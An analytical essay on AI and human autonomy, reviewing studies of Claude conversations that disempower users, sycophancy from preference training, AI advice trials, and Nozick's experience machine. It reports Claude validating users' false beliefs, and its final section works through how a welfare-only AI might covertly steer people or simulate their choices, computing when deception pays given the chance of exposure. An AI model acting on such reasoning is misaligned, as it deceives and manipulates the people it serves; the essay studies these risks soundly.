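A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what she did after the chat. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. The patient depends on the doctor's judgement, but she is harmed only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend gives it a lot of influence,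 but the messages may be exactly what she wants to say.

They looked for actual harm only in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. The signs were remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", or actions someone took because of a false belief.

| | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements not one's own | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
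| Actions out of line with one's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Milder potential was much more common, appearing in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations for each kind. The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was very rare. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

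Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also make the figures too high. Severe cases are so rare that a few false alarms would greatly inflate their rate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for false beliefs, half of the severe cases in that row would be mistakes. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. Their study is better evidence that these conversations happen, and of what they are about, than of how often they happen.

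In the summaries, some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted the answer. The most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs was by agreeing with what they already suspected, for example that their colleagues were plotting against them. It seldom invented falsehoods.

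These users asked for the influence, unlike people whom a default nudges towards an option. Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude going along instead of turning the question back to them. In self-determination theory, much of this is willing deference, which need not reduce felt autonomy. However, it may not always be informed. A user who asks Claude to write a message knows who wrote it, but one who asks whether her partner is a narcissist may not realise that Claude has heard only her side.

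Potential disempowerment also became more common as users' vulnerability increased. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About a quarter of the users who relied heavily on Claude lacked other support or had rejected it. For them, having nobody else to ask may have been a more pressing problem than losing autonomy.

### Approval before and after acting on the advice

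Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up in potentially disempowering conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
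| Value judgements not one's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions out of line with one's values | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher than other conversations. The pattern was the same across topics, so gratitude for help with relationships is not the only explanation. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to think for themselves. They may have liked Claude's warmth or detailed answers and not noticed who was making the decision. Still, if users noticed and disliked being disempowered, we would expect lower ratings.

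The low ratings in the right-hand column show that people who regret following the advice blame the conversation, but they don't show how many of those who follow it come to regret it. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then said that they regretted it at once or that "it wasn't me". These remarks describe an action that does not feel like one's own. However, the researchers used regret as one of the signs of actual harm, so poor ratings were to be expected from this group. Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was delighted with the result would not have been in it.

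People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in conspiracies or hidden surveillance, thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and appeared to act on these beliefs. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. According to the summary, the consequences included lost money, legal trouble, isolation and damage to health. Most of these users still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

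These users are the nearest real counterpart to the woman with the machine, because they probably felt that they were acting on their own convictions. Unlike her, though, they were not doing well. A false belief can harm someone without reducing her felt autonomy, because her plans then depend on something untrue. The users' autonomy was also not simulated in the strict sense, since they felt vindicated when Claude agreed with them, but nobody had set out to make them feel autonomous.

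### Training on momentary approval

Developers could produce that kind of agreement without intending to. To train an assistant, they commonly ask people which of two responses is better, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their answers. They then adjust the assistant to give responses that this model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this process rewards the assistant for telling them so. The resulting tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy. Most of these judgements also reflect what someone liked at the time, not whether they were glad of the advice a month later.

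Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering responses. They generated 360 conversations designed to elicit such responses from an assistant, for instance by having the user ask it to settle a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a preference model to pick the best reply from increasingly large sets, which imitates increasingly strong training. If the preference model favoured disempowerment, the chosen replies should have become more disempowering as the sets grew.

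The responses became little or no more disempowering, but they did not become less disempowering either. This is more reassuring than the users' ratings would suggest, possibly because the developers had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Still, ordinary training may do little to correct the problem. The conversations were also artificial and chosen to be difficult, so we cannot tell from them how a preference model affects everyday use.

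Another AI model judged which replies in the test were disempowering, and it sometimes made the mistake of treating two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase may make a user feel freer without changing Claude's influence on her. A developer who trained an assistant to score well on this test could end up with one that sounds respectful of people's autonomy but still decides for them.

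The share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers cannot say why. Assistants may have changed, users may have become readier to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but expects that reducing it further will not be enough, because users themselves ask for verdicts and scripts.

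### A trial of personal advice

Conversation records cannot show how people would have fared without the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that came closer to showing this, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with slightly different instructions given to the chatbot for each group. A ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies and interests.

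Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave people tips about their hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Participants followed advice on serious matters about as readily as advice on minor ones. Even among those who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

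The advice did not improve wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had been thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, this difference had gone. They scored 0.02 points lower than the control group on a combined wellbeing measure (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so the trial is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. People who followed the advice did report greater improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may be more motivated to change something in their lives.

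Luettgau and colleagues describe chatbots as highly influential without lasting psychological value. The claim about lasting value goes slightly beyond the evidence, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot. The claim about influence relies on participants' own reports of what they did. Following advice is also different from handing over a decision. A participant who took the suggestion to phone her sister may have wanted to do so for months, in which case the chatbot helped her act on her own values. The trial did not measure whether people felt that their choices were their own, so it can't show how the advice affected felt autonomy. In an exploratory analysis, however, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, which fits the concern about approval.

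The trial also tested a single session with one model, and a filter removed any harmful advice before participants saw it. Someone who consults an assistant every day for a year might fare better or worse. Newer research covers longer periods but mostly other uses of AI. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial, with American college students, of an app whose chatbot recommends wellbeing exercises rather than helping them make decisions.

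*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of chatbot characters twice and found that sustained companionship with the characters predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This would make relatedness the need at risk, though people already withdrawing from their friends could also have turned to chatbots for company.

### Students and young adults who rely on AI

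In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. This group typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week, but the dependent group's sessions were not reliably longer.

Some participants had handed over small decisions, such as where to eat, and others consulted a chatbot about work and health. One felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Several thought their abilities were fading. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code felt less able to write code, and another participant said, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot".

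Milton and colleagues conclude that dependence erodes all three of SDT's needs, but they did not measure those needs. Their evidence is stronger for competence than for autonomy, because participants said outright that they doubted their own skills. In SDT's terms, someone who gladly lets a chatbot pick a restaurant has lost no autonomy. The person who felt unable to decide anything without asking is a better example of lost autonomy, because she seems to have felt that she had to ask.

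In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 students in a Canadian software engineering class for one semester as they designed and built a web application in teams, with encouragement to use AI. Some let the AI make design decisions and then write code they could not evaluate. They ended up with a program they didn't understand, which left them more reliant on AI to fix it. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and cut off from their own work.

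Other students kept control or got it back. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote anything, and asked it to explain its code. They all knew enough to judge the results. Some learned this during the course, and said that looser deadlines and a class on working with AI had helped. Their experience suggests that dependence can be reversible, at least after a few months and in people who notice it. Informed deference also differed from uninformed deference in practice, because the students who could check the AI's work could also tell when to stop trusting it.

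In both studies, the standard questions did not capture what people said in their own words. Participants who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales, and Cassee and colleagues could not tell from students' multiple-choice answers that they had surrendered their judgement. The scales may be at fault, since researchers modelled many of them on addiction, or young people may say "dependent" when they mean only that they use something a lot. If the scales are at fault, a questionnaire about felt autonomy might also miss the early stages of reliance, when handing over decisions still feels convenient.

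### Help that makes people feel freer or more capable

In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), users from several walks of life most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives according to their own goals. A woman in Singapore had used it to improve how she communicated at work, which she thought was speeding up her career and would give her more money, freedom and choice. If she is right, AI has increased her actual autonomy as well as her sense of it. But people who have chosen to make a tool part of their lives have a reason to think well of it, and those who gave up on AI might have answered differently.

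Better evidence comes from studies that compare classes with and without AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) cites two, by Ma and Chen and by Schweder and colleagues. Students in the classes with AI reported more autonomy and competence, but relatedness improved much less. *Generative AI and student motivation*, a systematic review, suggests that AI supports autonomy by letting students set their own pace. For example, a shy student can ask for a fourth explanation without holding up the class.

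*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (Shao, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order among 206 American engineering students. The students thought that chatbots helped most by making them feel less incompetent, less by supporting autonomy, and least by making them feel connected to others. This was a single survey of perceived benefits, so it cannot show that the students' needs were better met than before. Feeling less incompetent may also come with learning less. Some of Milton's participants got better grades by having AI do their coursework and admitted that they were learning less. Competence can be simulated too, and this will become clear when students take an exam without AI.

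AI can raise people's confidence without taking over their decisions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a trial that Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. Some participants got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one of two versions of an agent that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Those with the agent more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The researchers asked them right after the conversation, before an appointment could test that confidence. Still, the agent was preparing people to take part in a decision about their own health rather than telling them what to do.

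AI help can make creative work feel less like one's own. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and UK. Creators found their AI-assisted work less authentic than work they had done alone, felt less intrinsic motivation for it, and reported more guilt, shame and disgust. The difference in authenticity was associated with a belief that the AI-assisted work contained less of their love, even after the researchers accounted for differences in effort and quality. Authenticity is part of SDT's definition of autonomy, so this is fairly direct evidence that AI help can lower felt autonomy.

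These results may differ because the effect depends on what someone wants from the task. The woman in Singapore wanted a better career, and writing clearer messages was a means to it. A songwriter who hands over her lyrics gives up the part she cares about. Carson and colleagues cite research in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership to AI than novices did, which fits this explanation because experts are more invested in the skill. None of these studies measured all three needs both before people started using AI and after months of use, so it remains unclear whether gains in felt autonomy last or turn into the helplessness that some young adults describe.

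Beliefs about who is helping also matter. Vu and colleagues gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat and told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but each student had the same human tutor both times. The students' median rating of their own competence was 10 out of 12 in both sessions. For relatedness they gave the "human" 19 out of 24 and the "AI" 16, and for support of their autonomy 29 and 27 out of 36. With so few students, none of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In interviews, though, 11 students questioned whether an AI could really care about them, and so discounted a real person's attention because of the label.

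## The experience machine and simulated choice

Some of the students who believed an AI was tutoring them wanted to know whether it really cared about them, not only how its messages made them feel. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such facts can affect a person's welfare if they make no difference to her experience. Robert Nozick gave the most famous argument that they can. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend when they are actually floating in a tank. They pick two years of experiences from a large library, don't know they are in the tank during that time, and then come out briefly to pick the next two.

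Nozick expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, such as a brave or kind one, and he thought someone who had floated in a tank for years would not be any sort of person. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up. In 1989 he added a reason that bears directly on autonomy. He thought people in the machine would make no choices, and that part of what we want to be real is "our actually (and freely) choosing, not merely the appearance of that".

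Suppose a machine is built to produce that appearance of choice. A man inside it seems to hesitate between a teaching job in Lisbon and one in Leeds. He lists the advantages of each, sleeps on it and picks Lisbon. The program produced the hesitation, the list and the decision, and he has decided nothing himself since he entered the machine. Like the woman whose machine steers her, he would still score as fully autonomous on SDT's questionnaire.

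He has lost more than she has, because her job and her friends are real. Nozick also considered a device closer to hers, a "result machine" that produces in the real world whatever its user would have produced. Nozick was most disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for them.

### What each theory implies

A theory of welfare explains what makes a life go well for the person living it, as opposed to what makes it morally good or useful to others. The main theories differ on how well life goes for the man in the machine.

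| Theory | What makes a life go well | The man in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | As well off as if he had really chosen, and better off if the machine is more pleasant |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Worse off than he thinks, if he wants to make his own choices |
| Life satisfaction | Judging that one's life is going well | Well off, because he judges that he is |
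| Objective list | Certain goods, whether or not one wants or enjoys them | Worse off, if actual autonomy is one of the goods |

Hedonism is one of several theories on which only a person's mental states matter to her welfare. A theory that counted felt autonomy as part of welfare would be another, and it would also imply that the man lacks nothing.

Desire theories seem to protect actual autonomy, because the man wants to choose his own job and has not done so, even if he believes he has. But they protect it only for people who want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* points out that some people would like to enter the machine, and on a desire theory their lives would go better inside it. Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and Bramble (2016), in *Experience Machine*, reads him as attacking desire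 theories as well as hedonism.

Objective lists usually include goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. If a philosopher adds actual autonomy to the list, the man lacks one of those goods by definition. But objective list theory doesn't settle what belongs on the list, so someone who doubts that autonomy belongs there will want an argument for including it.

### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

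A person can be satisfied with her life because someone has fooled her, which is awkward for life-satisfaction theories of wellbeing. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner proposed that satisfaction with one's life counts as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous.

On Sumner's account, satisfaction is informed if learning the relevant facts would not change it, and the person's own concerns determine which facts are relevant. A woman whose husband has been unfaithful for years is less well off than she feels if she would think worse of her life on finding out, but not if she wouldn't care. Likewise, the man in the machine is less well off than he feels if he would be appalled to learn that a program picked Lisbon. If he wouldn't mind and would ask to go back in, his ignorance does him no harm. Two men with identical experiences can therefore differ in welfare on this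 account.

By requiring that satisfaction be autonomous, Sumner means that people must judge their lives by their own standards, free of manipulation or indoctrination. They can do this without running their lives themselves. The man with failing eyesight whose daughter manages his money can meet both of Sumner's requirements, as long as he knows what she is doing and his trust in her is his own.

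This second requirement addresses a problem that Jon Elster and Amartya Sen raised in the 1980s. Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare means having what one wants, the fox is no worse off without the grapes, yet he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call such wants adapted preferences. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't notice the change in himself, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less.

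Sen was concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to be content with very little. He cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen saw no reason to think that the widows were healthier, and they seemed to have stopped expecting good health.

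The man in the machine still wants to choose and falsely believes that he is choosing, whereas someone who has adapted to a lack of choice knows that she isn't choosing and no longer minds. More information would not disturb her satisfaction, so it could be discounted only on the ground that her standards are not her own. That is hard to judge, because outside influences shape everyone's standards. SDT's test of whether she endorses her situation doesn't help, because a person who has adapted completely does endorse it.

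Sen's answer was to look at what people are actually able to do and be, instead of how satisfied they are. This avoids rewarding a government for lowering its citizens' hopes. But an outsider may then have to tell a contented woman that she is badly off, which people who hold subjective theories of welfare generally want to avoid.

### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists answer that people refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to how good life inside it would be. People may dislike drastic change, fear that the machine will break down, or doubt that it would feel as good as Nozick promised. They may also be thinking of others. In one survey, some participants said they could not ignore a husband and son, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside.

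*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) offers a bolder version of the reply, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. For instance, people might have come to value real friends because real friends usually make them happier, and still value them even when a simulation would be more fun. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument assumes that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure. People who turn down a lifetime of bliss seem to be a counterexample.

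Disbelief in the scenario is easier to check. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave 79 first-year students Nozick's original scenario and asked them to explain their answers. Of the 66 who refused, about a third gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, such as doubting that the machine would work. Without those students, about 77% of the rest still refused. Philosophers seem no better at accepting the scenario's terms. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found errors of this general kind among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did.

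### Asking people who are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they dislike change, they should also be reluctant to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes how Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 with groups of about 24 students. He asked them to imagine learning that someone had plugged their brains into an experience machine by mistake. They could stay and forget what they had learned, or go back to their real lives. Some students were told nothing about their real lives. Others read that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

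Weijers tried to eliminate the influence of people's preference for the familiar. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a similar story in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared a machine with a daily pill that makes almost all experiences pleasant but leaves a person in the ordinary world.

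| Survey | Situation | Chose life without the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, nothing known about real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life is in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Offered Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Weijers | Advising Boris, who was happier in the machine | 45% |
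| Hindriks and Douven | Offered a machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Offered a machine to avoid a mostly unpleasant future | 74% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Offered the pill | 47% |
| Rowland | Advising Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 90% |

De Brigard concluded that people value whatever life they already have, virtual or not. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have used such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their theory.

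The two cases about avoiding misery best support De Brigard's explanation. About three-quarters of Hindriks and Douven's participants would accept a mostly unpleasant future rather than enter a machine, but 87% of De Brigard's students would stay in one rather than go to prison. It is hard to see why people outside the machine should value reality so much more than people inside it. Still, students who chose to leave would have had very little autonomy in prison, and they would also have lost everyone they knew.

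Basil Smith made this last objection in 2011 and thought that it explained part of De Brigard's result. He also repeated one of De Brigard's scenarios with a more varied group of people from two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students. So the reluctance to leave is not peculiar to undergraduates. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation either, because about half of De Brigard's students would give up the only life they remembered for one about which they knew nothing. (With 24 people in the group, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.)

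Rowland's explanation is that many people value both pleasure and reality, but give more weight to pleasure. This fits the two results about Boris. A small majority advised him to enter the machine when it would make him happier, and nearly everyone advised against it when it wouldn't. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that when the machine offers no extra happiness, even a hedonist should choose reality, in case hedonism is wrong. That is a fair point about how much people value reality, since choosing it required no sacrifice. But Rowland also asked participants to explain their choice, and most of the 73 who chose the real life wrote that reality matters in itself. Only one wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose.

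Nearly all this research comes from Western countries. An exception is a 2021 study at a Chinese university, in which Inglis asked students whether it would be a good future if every sentient being were connected to a machine that produced constant pleasure. Only 5.3% said yes. But the machine would not simulate a life, so the students may have rejected it because such an existence seemed empty rather than because it was unreal.

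### Real choices in an unreal world

None of these surveys tests how much people value real choice on its own. Entering the machine means giving up real friends, real achievements and real decisions together, so a refusal doesn't show which of them the person wanted to keep. The pill leaves all three in place, which may be why more people would take it, though people are also more used to pills.

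Much of the reluctance to enter an experience machine comes from not wanting to leave family and friends. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered a machine to 140 Americans, and 58% turned it down. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, and only 32% of this group turned it down. Both groups read that they would feel as if they were making autonomous decisions in the machine but wouldn't really be making any. So two-thirds of the second group said that they would be better off with simulated autonomy than with actual autonomy in a world without anyone they loved. The machine also offered them vastly more enjoyable experiences and freedom from illness, so their answer doesn't mean that they thought actual autonomy worthless.

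Weijers changed the wording between two earlier studies in a way that comes closer to isolating choice. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", so they directed their own lives within a fake world. In the later version, it only "felt like" they made such decisions. In 2011, 75 of 124 students (60%) advised Boris to enter the machine, compared with 42 of 77 (55%) after the change. A drop is what one would expect if people value real choices, but this one could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 8. The students were also from different years, and many may not have noticed a few changed words in a long story.

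A proper test would randomly assign people to read about one of two machines. Both would offer the same pleasures and the company of the same real people, but the user's decisions would affect what happened next in only one of them. That would show whether people care about actual autonomy apart from everything else the experience machine takes away.

### Why preferences do not settle the matter

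Even a clear result from that experiment would be evidence about what people prefer, and people prefer many things that don't benefit them. A nurse may volunteer for a dangerous posting because patients need her there. People also misjudge their own good, as when someone stays in a miserable marriage because she is afraid to live alone. And a widely shared preference doesn't show that the thing people prefer is good in itself. Most people want money, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but mainly for what they can do with it.

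Nozick's supporters can accept this and make a more modest argument. If people still want to make their own choices when they understand the alternative and would get more pleasure from it, the best explanation may be that choosing is good for them. The strength of this argument depends on how well other explanations account for the preference. Status quo bias is a serious rival explanation, so the surveys substantially weaken the claim that the experience machine refutes hedonism outright.

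They have not shown that hedonism is true. Most people's refusal to enter the machine does not prove that actual autonomy is valuable, and it would not prove autonomy worthless if everyone happily entered. People can fail to miss something that matters, as Sen's widows did.

Preferences matter more directly to desire theorists, who think that what benefits people depends on what they want. The machine would then harm someone who wants to make her own decisions and benefit someone who wants only to feel that she does. But a survey of what people want cannot show that welfare consists in getting it.

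The same difficulty affects all the research on felt autonomy. Suppose a second man really hesitates between Lisbon and Leeds, really chooses Lisbon, and has exactly the same experiences there as the man in the tank. The two give the same answers on every questionnaire about their autonomy, mood and life satisfaction. A hedonist thinks they are equally well off, while a philosopher whose list of goods includes actual autonomy thinks the second man is better off. They can accept the same data and still disagree, because the questionnaires don't measure what they disagree about. Surveys in more countries or longer trials would not change this. Payne and Schimmack found that people who feel free rate their lives higher than their mood alone would predict, but that pattern could hold just as well among people whose choices were all simulated.

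Both sides can still use the data. The hedonist needs to know how much pleasure people get from feeling autonomous, and whether something else would give them more. The other philosopher needs to know what else people tend to gain or lose when they direct their own lives, such as skills and friends. But if she thinks the second man is better off simply because he really chose, she has to defend that with philosophical arguments, and so does the hedonist if he denies it.

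## Whether an AI that cared only about welfare would leave people in charge

Philosophers can leave open whether a real choice is better for someone than a simulated one, but a powerful AI built to improve people's lives would have to act on some answer. A hypothetical *welfare-only AI* is very capable, has the sole aim for humans that their lives go well, and gives their freedom no separate weight. It would leave people in charge only if that made them better off. Self-determination theory seems to offer some hope that it would leave them in charge.

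### The hopeful argument

1. The AI aims to make people as well off as possible.
2. People cannot be well off unless they feel autonomous.
3. The best way to make people feel autonomous is to give them actual autonomy.
4. So the AI will preserve people's actual autonomy.

Premise 1 is true of a welfare-only AI by definition, although a developer who tried to build one might end up with an AI that sought users' approval instead. Premise 2 is the strict claim, which surveys and trials have not established. Even if it were established, it would give the AI no reason to prefer a real choice to a convincing imitation, because it concerns the feeling of autonomy. The case for actual autonomy therefore depends on premise 3.

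Premise 3 holds fairly well when humans are in charge. An employer who wants her staff to feel trusted will usually do best by trusting them, because a sham consultation takes effort and employees may find out by talking to each other. In his essay *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that human helpers always leave people something to do for themselves. Even parents can't predict the future or manipulate their children in fine detail. An AI far more capable than any human might manage both, and Yudkowsky accepts that it might also be better at deceiving people.

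Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, explain why people might not notice that they had lost control. Our sense of having caused something depends largely on whether the result matches what we expected or intended. This is usually a good guide, but anyone who could make events match people's expectations could give them a false sense of control. Mitelut and colleagues argue that even enslaved people could satisfy all three of SDT's needs, by feeling close to one another, being good at forced work and choosing among the few options left to them. This example is unconvincing because enslaved people know that someone is forcing them, which SDT would count as frustrating their autonomy. The argument works better for the woman with the machine, who doesn't know that it is steering her.

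A defender of the hopeful argument could strengthen premise 2 to say that people need actual autonomy. Calvo, Peters and colleagues, including Ryan, partly support this in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020). They write that autonomy in using technology requires a feeling of willingness and an absence of pressure and deception. Their main example is a YouTube user who likes a slightly bigoted video and gets recommendations for more extreme ones, until it seems to him that everyone holds these views. Calvo and colleagues think he is "likely to feel highly autonomous" although the hidden selection may violate his autonomy.

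On this definition, an AI could not meet anyone's need for autonomy by deceiving them. But nearly all the evidence that autonomy improves wellbeing comes from questionnaires, and a user who didn't notice the deception would score well on them. Adding honesty to the definition of autonomy doesn't show that undetected deception reduces wellbeing.

### Four things the AI could do

Suppose a woman wants to put her savings into a café. A welfare-only AI could respond in at least four ways.

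| Option | What happens with the café |
|---|---|
| Leave people free | The AI answers her questions honestly. She opens the café and may lose everything. |
| Leave people free within protective limits | She runs the café as she likes, and the AI openly guarantees that she will keep her home if it fails. |
| Steer people unnoticed | The AI makes sure she never sees the advertisement for the premises, and prompts a friend to offer her a share in a safer business. |
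| Simulate choice altogether | She seems to plan, open and run a café in a virtual world, where the AI determines her decisions as well as their results. |

The AI might instead alter people so that they needed autonomy less. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), expects superintelligence to make human nature "fully malleable", which would make this possible.

Even if the AI left people free, they might not stay in charge for long. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people asking an AI to choose their dinners, jobs, partners and votes, and becoming "happy slaves". A speaker at the University of Oxford (2026) called this kind of help "autocomplete for life". Each extra decision people share with an AI may make them more productive, but eventually their judgement may no longer really be theirs. An AI that cared only about welfare would not object if people were doing well.

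Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thinks a well-designed AI should sometimes refuse to help people. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says such a machine would sometimes refuse, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces, because people don't want to become so dependent that they lose their abilities and autonomy. An AI that cared only about welfare would refuse only if refusing made people's lives go better.

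Protective limits can also reduce actual autonomy, depending on how they work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If you had been going to do nothing, it would have foreseen that and given you the whole million, so your decision to work made no difference to how much you ended up with. A gift of $1,000,000 whatever you did would have interfered less with your life, despite being larger, because you would have ended up with $1,999,750 and everything you earned would have added to your total.

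The café owner is also more in charge if the AI guarantees her home than if it secretly tops up her takings to the same total every month. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that the least harmful way to help people would be to give them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around, and no "meddling gods" who adjust each person's results.

Somebody still has to set the limits. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that even a superintelligent AI of good character might let people flourish only in areas it thought suitable for their abilities. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI that supports flourishing may, for the sake of someone's long-term good, resist what she says she wants, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. A welfare-only AI would keep adding limits as long as each one raised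 people's welfare by more than the loss of felt autonomy lowered it. It might start by guaranteeing the café owner's home and end by forbidding risky businesses.

### How likely exposure would have to be

Some invented numbers show how the AI might choose. Suppose that real freedom gives people an average welfare of 80 out of 100. Simulated autonomy gives them 90, because the AI can spare them most disappointments, but only 30 if they find out. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected welfare from simulation is

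90 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 90 − 60*p*

This is more than 80 whenever *p* is below 10/60, or one in six. An AI that put the chance of exposure at 10% would expect 84 from simulation, so it would choose simulation even though it expected one deception in ten to end badly.

Now suppose protective limits raise welfare under real freedom from 80 to 87. Simulation is then better only if 90 − 60*p* is more than 87, so the chance of exposure must be below 5%. The same AI would now leave people free within those limits.

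The thresholds also depend on how much harm exposure does. For example, people who found out halfway through their lives might have a welfare of 90 before and 30 after, for an average of 60.

| Average welfare if exposed | Simulation beats real freedom (80) if the chance of exposure is below | Simulation beats freedom within limits (87) if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 10% |
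| 30 | 17% | 5% |
| 0 | 11% | 3% |

In this example, improving free people's lives protects their freedom better than making discovery more painful. Raising free people's welfare from 80 to 87 cuts the threshold by 70%, while lowering the welfare of people who find out from 30 to 0 cuts it by only a third.

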